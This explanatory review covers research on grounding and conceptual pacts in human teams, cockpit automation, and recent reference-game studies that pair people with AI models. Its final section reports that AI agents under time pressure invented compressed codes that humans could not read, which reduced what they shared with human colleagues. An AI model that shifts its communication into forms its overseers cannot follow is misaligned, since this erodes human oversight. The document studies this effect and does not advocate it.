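# Measuring Common Ground and Mutual Predictability Between People and AI Systems

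## What do common ground and mutual predictability mean?

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and believe they share. Mutual predictability is how well each partner can predict what the other will do. Both ideas come from research on people. Psychologists used common ground to explain how two people converse without constant confusion, and researchers who study teams in settings such as cockpits and operating rooms used both ideas to explain how colleagues coordinate. Researchers can ask the same questions about a person working with an AI system.

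*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a chapter in the 2005 book *Organizational Simulation*, describes a failure of common ground between two crew members in a flight simulator. Fuel was leaking from one wing, which is a rare fault, and the crew suspected a broken gauge instead. The captain reasoned that a leak would make the wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. When they watched the tape afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he had said no because he was managing to keep it level. He had been so busy doing this that he lost track of the discussion and assumed the others already knew about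 the leak.

### Grounding in conversation

The captain and the first officer heard each other clearly but failed to establish that they meant the same thing by "trouble". In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term grounding for the process by which partners establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. They compare conversation to a piano duet. The two players need a large stock of shared knowledge to agree on what to play, and they have to update it from moment to moment to match each other's entrances and tempo.

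In their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases, so saying something is not enough to contribute it. In the presentation phase, A offers an utterance for B to consider, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence, A can believe that B understands. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will draw the right conclusion from it. In a real exchange they use as an example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Until she answered, Alan had uttered a question but had not succeeded in asking it. Barbara's query and Alan's "yeah" both belong to the acceptance phase of his question.

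When A speaks, B can end up in one of four states: she doesn't notice that A spoke, she notices but doesn't hear the words, she hears the words but doesn't understand them, or she understands. Barbara heard the end of Alan's question but didn't understand what he meant by it. Her reply was more useful to Alan than just "what?" because it showed him exactly where her understanding had failed.

One might suppose that partners only need to watch for signs of misunderstanding and can otherwise assume that all is well. Clark and Brennan reject this, because it would lead people to accept a good deal that they had little reason to accept. People look for positive evidence, which comes in three common forms:

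- acknowledgements, such as "uh huh" or a nod
- a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question
- continued attention, such as a steady gaze

Continued attention and a relevant next turn are positive evidence of understanding that needs no separate acknowledgement. An answer, for example, shows that its speaker understood the question and also moves the conversation on. Without such evidence, the demand for positive evidence would seem to lead to an infinite regress, since an "uh huh" is itself an utterance that somebody would have to acknowledge.

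The first officer's "no" misled everyone because it fitted both the question the captain meant to ask and the question the first officer heard. A relevant next turn is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of understanding, and a test that scored only whether a reply fits the question would have given the first officer a perfect score.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan define the grounding criterion as the mutual belief that the partners have understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two men meeting at a restaurant. If Don will be sitting at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that his message got through. People need more evidence when exchanging a telephone number.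 In a study of British directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time. Partners in the same conversation can also hold different criteria. A father teaching a game to his five-year-old may go on checking long after the boy is satisfied that he understands. A count of clarifying questions therefore means little unless one knows the purpose of the exchange.

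Grounding also takes effort, which the partners share. Clark and Brennan adopt a principle of least collaborative effort, on which the partners try to minimise the work that both of them do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance. It replaces the older principle that speakers should produce, with as little effort as possible, an utterance that the listener will understand at once. Speakers often fail to do this because they run short of time, make mistakes, or don't know enough about the listener to choose the right words. The newer principle explains why a speaker may offer a clumsy description in a questioning tone and let the listener complete it. It also explains why people prefer to correct their own slips, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns. Effort therefore has to be measured across the pair. If one partner's messages get shorter while the other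 has to ask more questions, the pair may have saved no effort.

The cheapest technique varies with the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may or may not have:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Copresence | The partners share the same surroundings |
| Visibility | They can see each other |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives at roughly the time its sender produces it |
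| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over earlier messages |
| Revisability | The sender can edit a message before the receiver sees it |

Face-to-face talk has only the first six properties, and a letter has only the last two. Taking a property away makes some techniques harder to use. A well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort on the telephone, but on a keyboard it is hard to time and may interrupt the other typist. The list has eleven costs of this kind, including those of formulating a message, delaying it, changing speakers and making a repair (detecting a misunderstanding and correcting it). A typed chat with an AI system resembles the keyboard conferencing of 1991. The turns stay in order and remain on the screen, but neither side can nod or frown while the other is composing. When people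 and AI systems struggle to establish common ground over text, the medium may be part of the reason, so a fair comparison would put two people in the same medium.

### The matching task and conceptual pacts

To study grounding, psychologists needed a task in which two people had to agree repeatedly on what they were talking about. Krauss and Weinheimer devised one in the 1960s, but later researchers, including those who have given one of the two roles to an AI system, modeled their tasks on the version in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), *Referring as a collaborative process*. Two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game of tangram. One student, the director, had cards laid out in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the second set in that order. They could talk as much as they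 liked. Each pair did this six times with the same figures, in a new order each time. The eight pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Directors' descriptions shrank from an average of 41 words per figure in the first round to 8 in the sixth, while their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the last round called it "the ice skater". The share of figures that a pair settled with just one description from the director and one "okay" from the matcher rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

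Descriptions may also get shorter because fewer figures remain as a pair works through the 12 positions, so each one takes less information to pick out. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that this should happen equally in every round, but descriptions lost 4.6 words per position in the first round, 1.0 in the second and only 0.4 in the sixth. Part of that change arises because a description of eight words has little room to shrink. But the loss per position also fell as a share of average length, from about 11% to 5%. By the end, the pairs seem to have been relying on names they had already agreed on and much less on which figures were left.

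An earlier result from Krauss and Weinheimer supports the same reading. Speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated rounds only when their listeners could talk back, which is hard to explain by practice alone.

In 1996, Brennan and Clark named these agreements "conceptual pacts", meaning temporary agreements between two partners on how to describe a particular thing, and so on how to think of it. The initial choice of words is fairly arbitrary. In one of their studies, people in two separate conversations had only a 10% chance of picking the same term for the same common object, yet partners within a conversation soon settled on one.

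It is less clear why partners keep using a shared term. *When conceptual pacts are broken* describes two possible explanations. People may simply be following precedent, reusing the words they last connected with the object, or they may have formed a pact, which holds between these two people and lets each expect the other to keep to it. These explanations lead to different predictions when somebody changes partners. "The ice skater" should work just as well with a stranger if the term rests on precedent, but if it rests on a pact, the stranger has agreed to nothing and may need the longer description again. Researchers still dispute how far pacts depend on the partner. Pacts also seem to be looser than the word suggests, since later experiments found little evidence that the agreed names survive a change in the goal of the task or in what the partners need to know.

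This dispute also affects how to test an AI partner. Word counts that fall over six rounds with the same partner are consistent with both accounts, so the test also needs a round with a new partner, or one in which the old partner abruptly stops using the agreed name.

### From conversation to joint activity

Klein and colleagues, who study decision-making and the design of automation, asked how much of Clark's analysis of conversation also held for relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football. They warn against pushing the analogy too far, because a conversation has no leader giving orders and lacks the precisely timed, rehearsed plan that a relay team depends on. Still, they found that the same account of coordination covered all these cases better than earlier definitions, most of which assumed a common goal. Drivers on a motorway, for example, coordinate even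 though they have no common goal beyond staying alive.

An activity is joint when the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the other's. Two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together have worked in parallel, because neither's work depended on the other's. Much current work with AI agents is not joint activity by this standard, since nearly everything depends on the first message when a person hands over a task and comes back for the result.

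Partners in a joint activity enter what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the work of coordinating. Each party gives up some short-term goals for the sake of the activity, tries to detect and repair any loss of common ground, and tells the others before dropping out. The parties have to keep renewing the agreement.

Their example, adapted from the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and is going somewhere near his home. Bob could simply follow her, but he will lose her if she speeds through traffic or runs a red light, so she should know he is behind her. Suppose a third person arranges the convoy and Bob never learns whether Alice agreed. When she turns down one side street after another, he may decide she is lost and give up, leaving her to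 circle back and look for him. If he takes a wrong turn, she may conclude that he now knows his way, and drive off. Once the two have agreed directly, Alice slows down, stays behind clusters of cars and passes up a shorter route because it is harder to follow, and each must signal before leaving the convoy.

The side streets example shows how closely common ground and mutual predictability are connected. Alice makes the same turns whether or not she and Bob have the agreement, but Bob needs it to make sense of them and draws the wrong conclusion without it.

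Klein and colleagues derive three requirements from cases like this, and most of the tests researchers later built for AI partners concern one of them.

Mutual predictability requires each party to be able to foresee the other's actions with reasonable accuracy, including how long they will take and how difficult they will be. Each also has a duty to act predictably. When both know the routine, even inaction is informative. If a colleague who would normally react to a problem does not, the problem is probably absent. A partner who can imagine the situation from the other's position will predict better than one who assumes that everybody sees it the same way.

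Predictions of this kind draw mostly on common ground, the next requirement. It comes from what the parties knew before they started, what has happened between them since, and what the current state of the work shows. The parties don't need to know the same things, but they do need a working idea of each other's roles, skills, goals and workload. A surgeon and an anaesthetist, for example, are useful to each other because they know different things. Klein and colleagues think that common ground constantly erodes as people see different data and interpret it differently, so a good team keeps noticing and repairing the gaps.

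The remaining requirement is directability, the capacity of one partner to change what the other is doing as conditions change. Without it, the partners are not coordinating, even if they work in the same place.

Partners lose time coordinating when one waits for another, when they hand work over, when an instruction to change direction is slow to reach everyone, and when they have to work out which of them caused a fault. Teams are tempted to signal each other less to save effort, but this tends to create more work later.

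Klein and colleagues repeatedly met a failure in which one person wrongly believes that a second person knows something. The second has no idea that he ought to know it, so he never asks, and the first takes his silence as confirmation. A speaker named Gary once sent a colleague to Vienna in his place and had an assistant pass on "the presentation". Gary meant this to include the handouts for an exercise, but the assistant took it to mean only the slide file. The colleague had never heard of the exercise, and they discovered the gap only because Gary stopped by the colleague's office the day before the trip. Gary had assumed that the message got through because the file had arrived, which was weak evidence. It is safer to infer an earlier step from a later one, since a person who acts correctly on a message has almost certainly read it. A tester can likewise give more weight to what a partner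 does with an instruction than to the partner's word that it was clear.

### Machines as partners

Pilots were among the first to work with automated systems that could act without their input, and much of the evidence on automation comes from cockpits. In one simulator study, pilots programmed a set of altitude limits for their approach and then received a late change of runway. When they entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted the limits without alerting them. A human co-pilot would have known that the limits still applied. Of the 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed too late to stop the aircraft from breaking the limits, and 2 noticed in time.

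Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that many of these systems work only because their operators keep compensating for machines that communicate poorly, so blaming such failures on human error is backwards. They ask designers to build in two properties from the start. Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to. The flight computer was directable enough, since it accepted the new runway at once, but it was not observable enough, because the only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the display.

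William Clancey, a computer scientist, preferred to call software agents assistants rather than teammates, because he held that real collaboration takes a being with its own projects and a kind of consciousness. Klein and colleagues sympathise but keep the vocabulary of teams because it helps designers avoid nasty surprises. Clancey's objection applies to their first criterion, since nobody can directly observe whether a machine intends to work together with anyone. It is a much smaller problem for the three requirements, which concern behaviour that a test can record.

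In 2004, the same group listed ten challenges for automation. The table pairs each challenge with a behaviour an observer could check. Several of these behaviours are examples from the list itself.

| Challenge for the agent | A behaviour to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Enter into a Basic Compact | Announces that it cannot do its part before a partner finds out |
| 2. Model its partners' intentions and actions | Notices that a partner is stuck or has left the usual path |
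| 3. Be mutually predictable | Takes the next step that its partner forecast |
| 4. Be directable | Changes course when a person changes the limits on what it may do |
| 5. Reveal its status and intentions | States its current target and its next action |
| 6. Interpret its partners' signals | Responds to a pause or a quickening pace |
| 7. Negotiate goals | Lays out its current and possible goals when the situation changes |
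| 8. Plan collaboratively | Accepts amendments to a plan while carrying it out |
| 9. Help to manage attention | Warns of trouble before reaching the limit of what it can correct |
| 10. Keep down the cost of coordination | Hands over information in a form that suits the person |

The first officer's case illustrates the ninth challenge. An autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing so smoothly that the crew learns of the ice only when the autopilot can no longer correct for it, and they then take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The first officer did much the same by hand. In both cases good performance hid information that the partner needed, which is a reason not to infer good teamwork from a good result.

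Several of the challenges conflict with each other. Klein and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable may also make them less predictable, and that operators may hesitate to adjust their own habits to a system that keeps adjusting to them. As a partial remedy, they propose policies, which are explicit limits that people can change at any time and that software outside the agent enforces. Adaptation doesn't always make a partner less predictable, though, since the students in the matching task adapted to each other constantly and still became easier to follow. But the students kept a new name only if the other partner accepted it, while the flight computer changed its settings without seeking anyone's acceptance. The harm may come from unannounced adaptation rather than from adaptation itself. An experiment could test this by letting an agent adapt in two conditions and announce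 its changes in only one.

Charles Billings and David Woods, who both studied cockpit automation, were more pessimistic. They thought people and machines differ so basically in their ability to coordinate that human-machine teams will always be hard to design. Klein and colleagues largely agreed, and expected that agents might at best join a team the way a young child can, taking words literally and missing nuance. They wrote that route-planning websites could find the fastest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller already knows. That example is now dated, since a language model can ask the traveller. Experiments are needed to test whether it does ask and then uses the answer, and to measure the asymmetry that Billings and Woods thought was permanent.

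## Do people and AI systems build common ground over repeated tasks?

Two people who repeat a matching task need fewer words each time and make fewer mistakes. Researchers have recently run the same kind of task with an AI system in one or both roles. When a person works with an ordinary commercial model, the pair usually does worse than two people and gains less from practice. Two copies of the same model can do very well together, but they keep using long descriptions unless researchers explicitly tell them to be brief. Results differ on whether AI pairs become more or less accurate with repetition, and some of the difference seems to come from how researchers set up the tests.

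### A puzzle for one person and one AI system

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle that psychologists had used with pairs of people. One partner, the director, sees a target pattern of four tiles and tells the other, the matcher, how to build it. The matcher cannot see the target and has 24 tiles to choose from, many of them similar. After a practice puzzle, each pair solves four more. The targets use the same tiles in new arrangements, so a pair can reuse a name they have agreed on, such as "the spiral", and can learn that most of the 24 tiles are never needed.

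Forty people exchanged typed messages with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Twenty people were directors and twenty were matchers. In half of the pairs, the director also received a picture of the matcher's work with each of the matcher's messages (a "shared view"). Each combination of role and view had only ten people.

Poelitz and colleagues measured what happened at three levels:

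- **Task:** whether the finished pattern matched the target exactly, and how many words and turns the pair needed.
- **Communication:** how many messages presented a piece, asked for clarification, repaired a misunderstanding or accepted what the partner had said. Another language model, GPT-5.2, sorted the messages into these four kinds.
- **Reference:** which phrases each partner used for the pieces, whether both partners used them, and whether they were descriptions ("the piece with stripes") or identifiers ("piece 3").

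At the task level, a shared view made success more likely, as it does for two people. Practice had no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without the shared view.

The word counts are harder to interpret. Human directors used fewer words from puzzle to puzzle when they could see the matcher's work, as expected if common ground was growing. GPT-4.1 as director used fewer words only when it could not see the work. Poelitz and colleagues think this happened because the model did little to check understanding, not because the pair had become more efficient. A falling word count can mean that two partners understand each other or that one of them has stopped checking, so the other two levels are useful.

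In the new study, pairs with a human director and GPT-4.1 as matcher made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view. Most of their messages simply accepted what the partner had said. The drop was unexpected because pairs of people in similar puzzles had compensated for losing the shared view by talking more. Kraut, Gergle and colleagues found that these pairs confirmed more often, gave more detailed descriptions and asked more questions.

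Some of this drop may be unavoidable, since a director who cannot see a misplaced piece has no reason to correct it. But a matcher can ask "which red piece?" whether or not the director can see the board, so the drop in clarifying questions is better evidence of a problem. GPT-4.1 had similar trouble as director. When one person working without a shared view asked "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece, though it could have asked the person to describe the board.

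The partners also did not settle on common names for the pieces. Most of the phrases came from GPT-4.1 alone, which kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after "the checkerboard" would have been enough. The number of phrases both partners used fell over the four puzzles. However, GPT-4.1 had to refer to pieces by number in the code that moved them, and after it mentioned these numbers in its messages, some people began to write instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This resembles a conceptual pact, but only the person adapted, and the person had to remember the numbers or ask for them again.

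Corrections did not always last either. One director told GPT-4.1 to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same instruction again in the next puzzle.

The study included no pairs of people. Poelitz and colleagues instead compared their results with older experiments, many of them on spoken conversation, so some of the difference may be due to typing rather than to GPT-4.1.

### Baskets in four pairings

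In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by having pairs of people type to each other through the same interface. An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Their task closely follows Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's 1986 matching task, but it has four rounds and uses pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. The matcher also has several extra baskets to choose from.

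The study compared 89 pairs: 32 with two people, 22 with a human director and an AI matcher, 17 with an AI director and a human matcher, and 18 with AI in both roles. The AI system was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Zeng and colleagues turned off its step-by-step reasoning so that it would reply at roughly the speed of conversation.

The table gives the average change from one round to the next. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant.

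| Director and matcher | Accuracy (points) | Total words | Turns | Words in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | +4.0* | −74.9* | −4.1* | −36.6* |
| AI and AI | −5.3* | +10.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| AI and human | −15.3* | −24.7 | +0.2 | −37.3* |
| Human and AI | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7* | −32.0* |

Human pairs started at 80% accuracy and finished above 90%, and they needed fewer words and turns as they went on. Pairs with an AI director and a human matcher started slightly higher, at 85%, but their accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round, or about 46 points between the first round and the fourth. Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher had the lowest accuracy in the first round, did not improve, and used far more words than any other pairing.

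The transcripts show more clearly what common ground the human pairs had built. One pair agreed to call a basket the "scary rodent". A director in another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to anyone who had not been there.

By comparison, a human director had to describe a basket shaped like a rabbit to GPT-5.2. In the second round, the director called it the front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and the model asked whether it had little feet. The director began mentioning the feet, and by the fourth round had stopped mentioning the eyes and wrote only "the front facing rabbit with feet". The model replied that it had placed the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet. As with the numbered puzzle pieces, the person adapted to the model's wording, but the model did not adapt in return.

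Human matchers rated how much their collaboration with the director had improved over time on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.88 with a human director and 2.12 with an AI director.

The fall in accuracy less clearly reflects a failure of common ground. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or went back to one it had already described. When one matcher objected "that was already placed", the model said "Got it" and told the matcher that the basket was correct for the current position. A matcher can understand an out-of-order description perfectly and still put the basket in the wrong place. The accuracy figures therefore combine errors from losing track of the list with errors from failing to agree on names.

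A measure of how far directors reuse their words is closer to the second problem. Zeng and colleagues call it relative lexical overlap. For each basket, they take the content words in the current description, leaving out words such as "the" and "with", and calculate what share of them also appeared in the previous round's description of the same basket:

relative lexical overlap = content words shared with the previous description ÷ all content words in the current description

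Suppose a director says "the tall wicker basket with a dark handle" in one round and "the dark handle" in the next. Both content words in the new description, "dark" and "handle", appeared before, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. If the order is reversed, only two of the five content words in the new description appeared before, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Adding new words lowers the score but dropping words does not, which suits the way people shorten names.

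However, a director who repeats the long description word for word also gets an overlap of 5 ÷ 5 = 1, so a high overlap is evidence of an efficient agreed name only if the descriptions also get shorter.

Overlap was always at least 60% for the AI pairs and stayed above 50% for the human pairs. But the AI directors used about 450 words per round to describe the baskets, or about 37 words per basket, and this hardly changed. When an AI director worked with a human matcher, the descriptions got shorter after the first round, but the overlap fell by about 0.1 per round because the director kept introducing new details. The matcher then had to work out whether a new detail meant a different basket.

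### Why two studies of AI pairs disagreed

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (February 2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result for AI pairs. Each pair went through a set of 10 tangram figures five times, swapping the roles of describer and matcher after every description. The matcher could not reply and only chose a figure, after which both partners learned whether the choice was right. The model was GPT-5, released in August 2025, with its reasoning set to low.

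Two copies of GPT-5 placed 56% of the figures correctly the first time through the set, 86% the second time and 99% by the fourth. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93%. The AI pairs kept their descriptions long, averaging 58 words at the start and 56 at the end, while people shortened theirs from 20 words to 6.

Pairs of one person and one copy of GPT-5 improved their accuracy from 54% to about 70%. Pairs of two people gained only 12 points. Jones and colleagues describe the mixed pairs as failing to form conventions, but the gain shows that the partners learned something from each other, or at least from the feedback. The mixed pairs still finished below where human pairs had started, and they needed about 30 words per description even at the end.

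The AI pairs also had about twice the word overlap of the human pairs by the end. Jones and colleagues used a different measure, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that appear in both descriptions by the number that appear in either. Counting content words, cutting "the tall wicker basket with a dark handle" to "the dark handle" gives 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Shortening a description therefore lowers the score, so the human pairs may have scored lower partly because they were good at shortening their descriptions. The effect may be small in practice, since Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the two measures in their data.

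Members of both groups then worked together to find out why their results differed. In June 2026, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, ran 40 sessions of the basket task with AI in both roles. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, and gave each model one of two sets of instructions:

- The implicit prompt, modelled on the original basket study, told the director to be "concise but informative" and to favour short turns.
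- The explicit prompt came from a second experiment by Jones and colleagues. It told the director to make descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use only one or two words in later rounds. It added that the partner was waiting while messages arrived at half a second per character.

With the implicit prompt, both models remained wordy. GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and both fell only modestly over five rounds. The explicit prompt cut word use by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5's descriptions of all 12 baskets shrank from a total of 59 words in the first round to 33 in the fifth, or fewer than three words per basket. By the fifth round, relative lexical overlap had reached 1 and accuracy was 97.5%.

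The models could therefore produce short, stable names, but a general request for concise and informative messages did not lead them to say less as the rounds went on. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) found much the same with earlier models, including GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Given only the rules of the game, these three models wrote longer messages over time. When also asked to give no more information than necessary and to consider how much the listener still needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept changing the words. All three behaved roughly like people only when told both to shorten their messages and to reuse earlier words.

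The difference in length in the June experiment may not come entirely from the instruction to be brief. As Zeng, Paige and colleagues acknowledge, the two prompts also differ in their instructions on answer format, reasoning and how partners should interact. An experiment that changed only the instruction to be brief would be more convincing.

Its accuracy results are just as important for interpreting the earlier work. Accuracy was high throughout, even for GPT-5.2 with the implicit prompt, whereas in the original study the accuracy of pairs of the same model with similar instructions fell from 92% to 77% over four rounds.

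Zeng, Paige and colleagues had changed several parts of the set-up in the meantime. They corrected the code, gave the matcher a picture of its progress instead of a text summary, and kept the images from earlier rounds available to the model, marked to show which placements had been right. In the original set-up, the model still had every earlier description but no longer had the images of the baskets. It might have the name "the squat oval one" with no picture to connect it to, whereas a person would remember what the basket looked like.

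So the earlier decline in AI pairs may partly reflect the information available to the model. Small follow-up runs in the original study are another reason for caution. With low or medium reasoning, GPT-5.2 pairs scored 92% or 100% in every round. Zeng and colleagues saw no evidence of common ground in these runs because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts at 92% or higher has little room to improve.

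It is unknown whether the same changes would help an AI director working with a person, because the June experiment included no people. Better information might have prevented some of the errors behind the loss of 15.3 points per round. For example, the original director often got the order of the baskets wrong, and the new set-up labels each image with its round and warns the director that the baskets are in a new order. The wordiness is a more robust finding, because it persisted after the corrections and appeared in both groups' experiments.

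### Does a prompted short name count as common ground?

Zeng, Paige and colleagues think the short names in their experiment probably result from following instructions rather than from anything like the common ground that people establish. But an instruction to save words might only supply an incentive that models lack. People shorten their descriptions because speaking and listening take effort, and a model has no comparable reason to be brief. Even with the instruction, the model still has to choose words that its partner will understand.

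*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument some support by training a model with such an incentive. The researchers had a version of Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, play matching games with another model. For each picture, the director model wrote four descriptions, and the matcher model guessed from each one. The researchers then trained the director to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess. They used no recordings of people playing repeated games.

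When the trained model directed human matchers, its messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game while the matchers' success rose by 16%. For tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end, people also responded faster to this model than to versions without the same training. The training had to reward both success and brevity, because a model trained only for success made its messages 7% longer over the game, and one trained only for brevity was harder to understand.

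This is the best evidence so far that a person and a model can become more efficient together. The matchers did better with fewer words, which suggests they were relying on what earlier messages had meant. But the games were simple. Each had only four pictures, and the human matcher could choose one but could not answer or ask a question.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) got a smaller effect from a different kind of training. They trained a 2024 version of Gemma 2 on examples from television scripts in which characters mention something at length and later refer to it briefly. In a word-guessing game, the trained model shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, while people ended at 17. The human average covers only people who formed stable names, because the researchers excluded the 35.5% of participants who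 kept changing their descriptions, apparently after misreading the instructions.

Prompted short names are also doubtful evidence of common ground. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 directors used about five words per basket in the first round, before the partners had any shared history. People start with long descriptions because they do not yet know how their partners will interpret the shapes, whereas two copies of one model share nearly everything before they begin. Repeating the task is meant to show whether partners add to what they already share, and partners who use short names from the start have little to add.

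If AI pairs succeed mainly because both partners interpret things the same way, pairs of different models should struggle, and they did in the follow-up runs of the basket study. GPT-5.2 paired with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never got more than 62.5% of the baskets right in a round. When GPT-5.2 directed Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Zeng and colleagues ran each combination at most twice, so these results are only suggestive.

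Jones and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly with people. In the first experiment, 68% of the descriptions in human pairs compared the figure to something, as in "the ice skater", while only 5% in AI pairs did. GPT-5 mostly listed triangles and angles, sometimes adding a comparison. For the second experiment, the researchers prompted GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. If style had been the problem, mixed pairs should now have caught up with human pairs.

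With the new prompt, messages in the human-AI pairs became as short as those between people, and accuracy was slightly better than with the ordinary prompt. But human pairs were still far more accurate and reused more of each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt were both brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues conclude that forming a convention depends on the pair and not just on each partner's abilities. Their explanation is that partners need to see the figures similarly enough to build on each other's descriptions.

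With the new prompt, GPT-5 was more likely to reuse a description after a human matcher had understood it than after the matcher had chosen the wrong figure, which was not the case with the ordinary prompt. This change is hard to dismiss as style, because part of what a conceptual pact requires is that speakers keep a name because their partner accepted it.

Partners can also use the same words without having learned them from each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5, this time with its reasoning set to high. To check where the shared words came from, they also built artificial pairs by combining one side of a conversation with the other side of a different pair's conversation, at a point where both pairs were describing the same piece. The two speakers in an artificial pair had each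 described the piece before, but never to each other. If partners share words because of their history together, the overlap should largely disappear in the artificial pairs.

In the human recordings, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, but the 21 artificial pairs, made up of people who had not talked to each other, had only 14 such expressions among them. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both real and artificial pairs, so even copies that had never interacted described the pieces in almost the same terms.

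History may still have made some difference to the GPT-5 pairs. Their turns were about eight times as long as those of the human pairs, so nearly every turn was bound to contain some shared expression. When Wang and colleagues measured the amount of shared wording, the real AI pairs had slightly more than the artificial ones in the middle rounds. The AI pairs also had less opportunity to develop a name for each piece, because they referred to it fewer than two times on average, compared with almost four for the human pairs.

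The control is still valuable because it applies to every overlap score in this line of research, including relative lexical overlap. A score of 1 between rounds shows that a director is consistent, but not that the director and matcher agreed on anything.

It seems reasonable to count a short name as evidence of common ground if the partner understands it and if it works because of what the two have done together. Partners in the prompted AI pairs understand each other's short names, but it is doubtful how far those names depend on their shared history. When GPT-5 is given the human-style prompt and paired with a person, the person often doesn't understand its short names. The trained Gemma model seems to meet both conditions, at least in small games. Whether a name arose spontaneously matters less to someone who has to work with the system, although a model that needs a special instruction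 for every task will not help much in tasks that nobody anticipated.

### Later models

The newest model tested with people in these experiments is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Companies have since released several stronger models, which may behave differently. Results for AI pairs already vary by model. *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and Conwell (2025) with five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds of tangrams, while the AI pairs formed no comparable conventions. Soon afterwards, GPT-5 reached 99% in a similar game.

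*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 2026 models. In its invented emergency, one AI agent can see an alien patient's symptoms and another has the list of treatments. Each character the agents send during a round uses up one second of the time they have to save the patient. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 over 15 rounds, with a limit of either 150 or 2,000 characters per round. In some runs, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds without using up any of that time.

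The agents kept writing ordinary English under the generous limit, but when the limit was tight and they could confer, they developed compressed codes that were important for success. Because the pressure to compress came from the task, the result is harder to attribute to a prescribed message length. However, the agents did seem to need the discussions, where they could agree on their terms openly.

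Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also replaced one of the agents with a newcomer. Psychologists make a similar change of partner to test whether a name is specific to one pair. The newcomer could read messages and actions from earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the agents had defined their terms. It could still learn the code, and it asked more questions about terms whose meaning it could not infer from their parts. Even weaker models that had failed to invent a code could learn an existing one.

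People could not understand the codes. Two AI agents can therefore increase their common ground with each other while reducing what they share with a human colleague, and a test that includes only AI agents would show this as an improvement.

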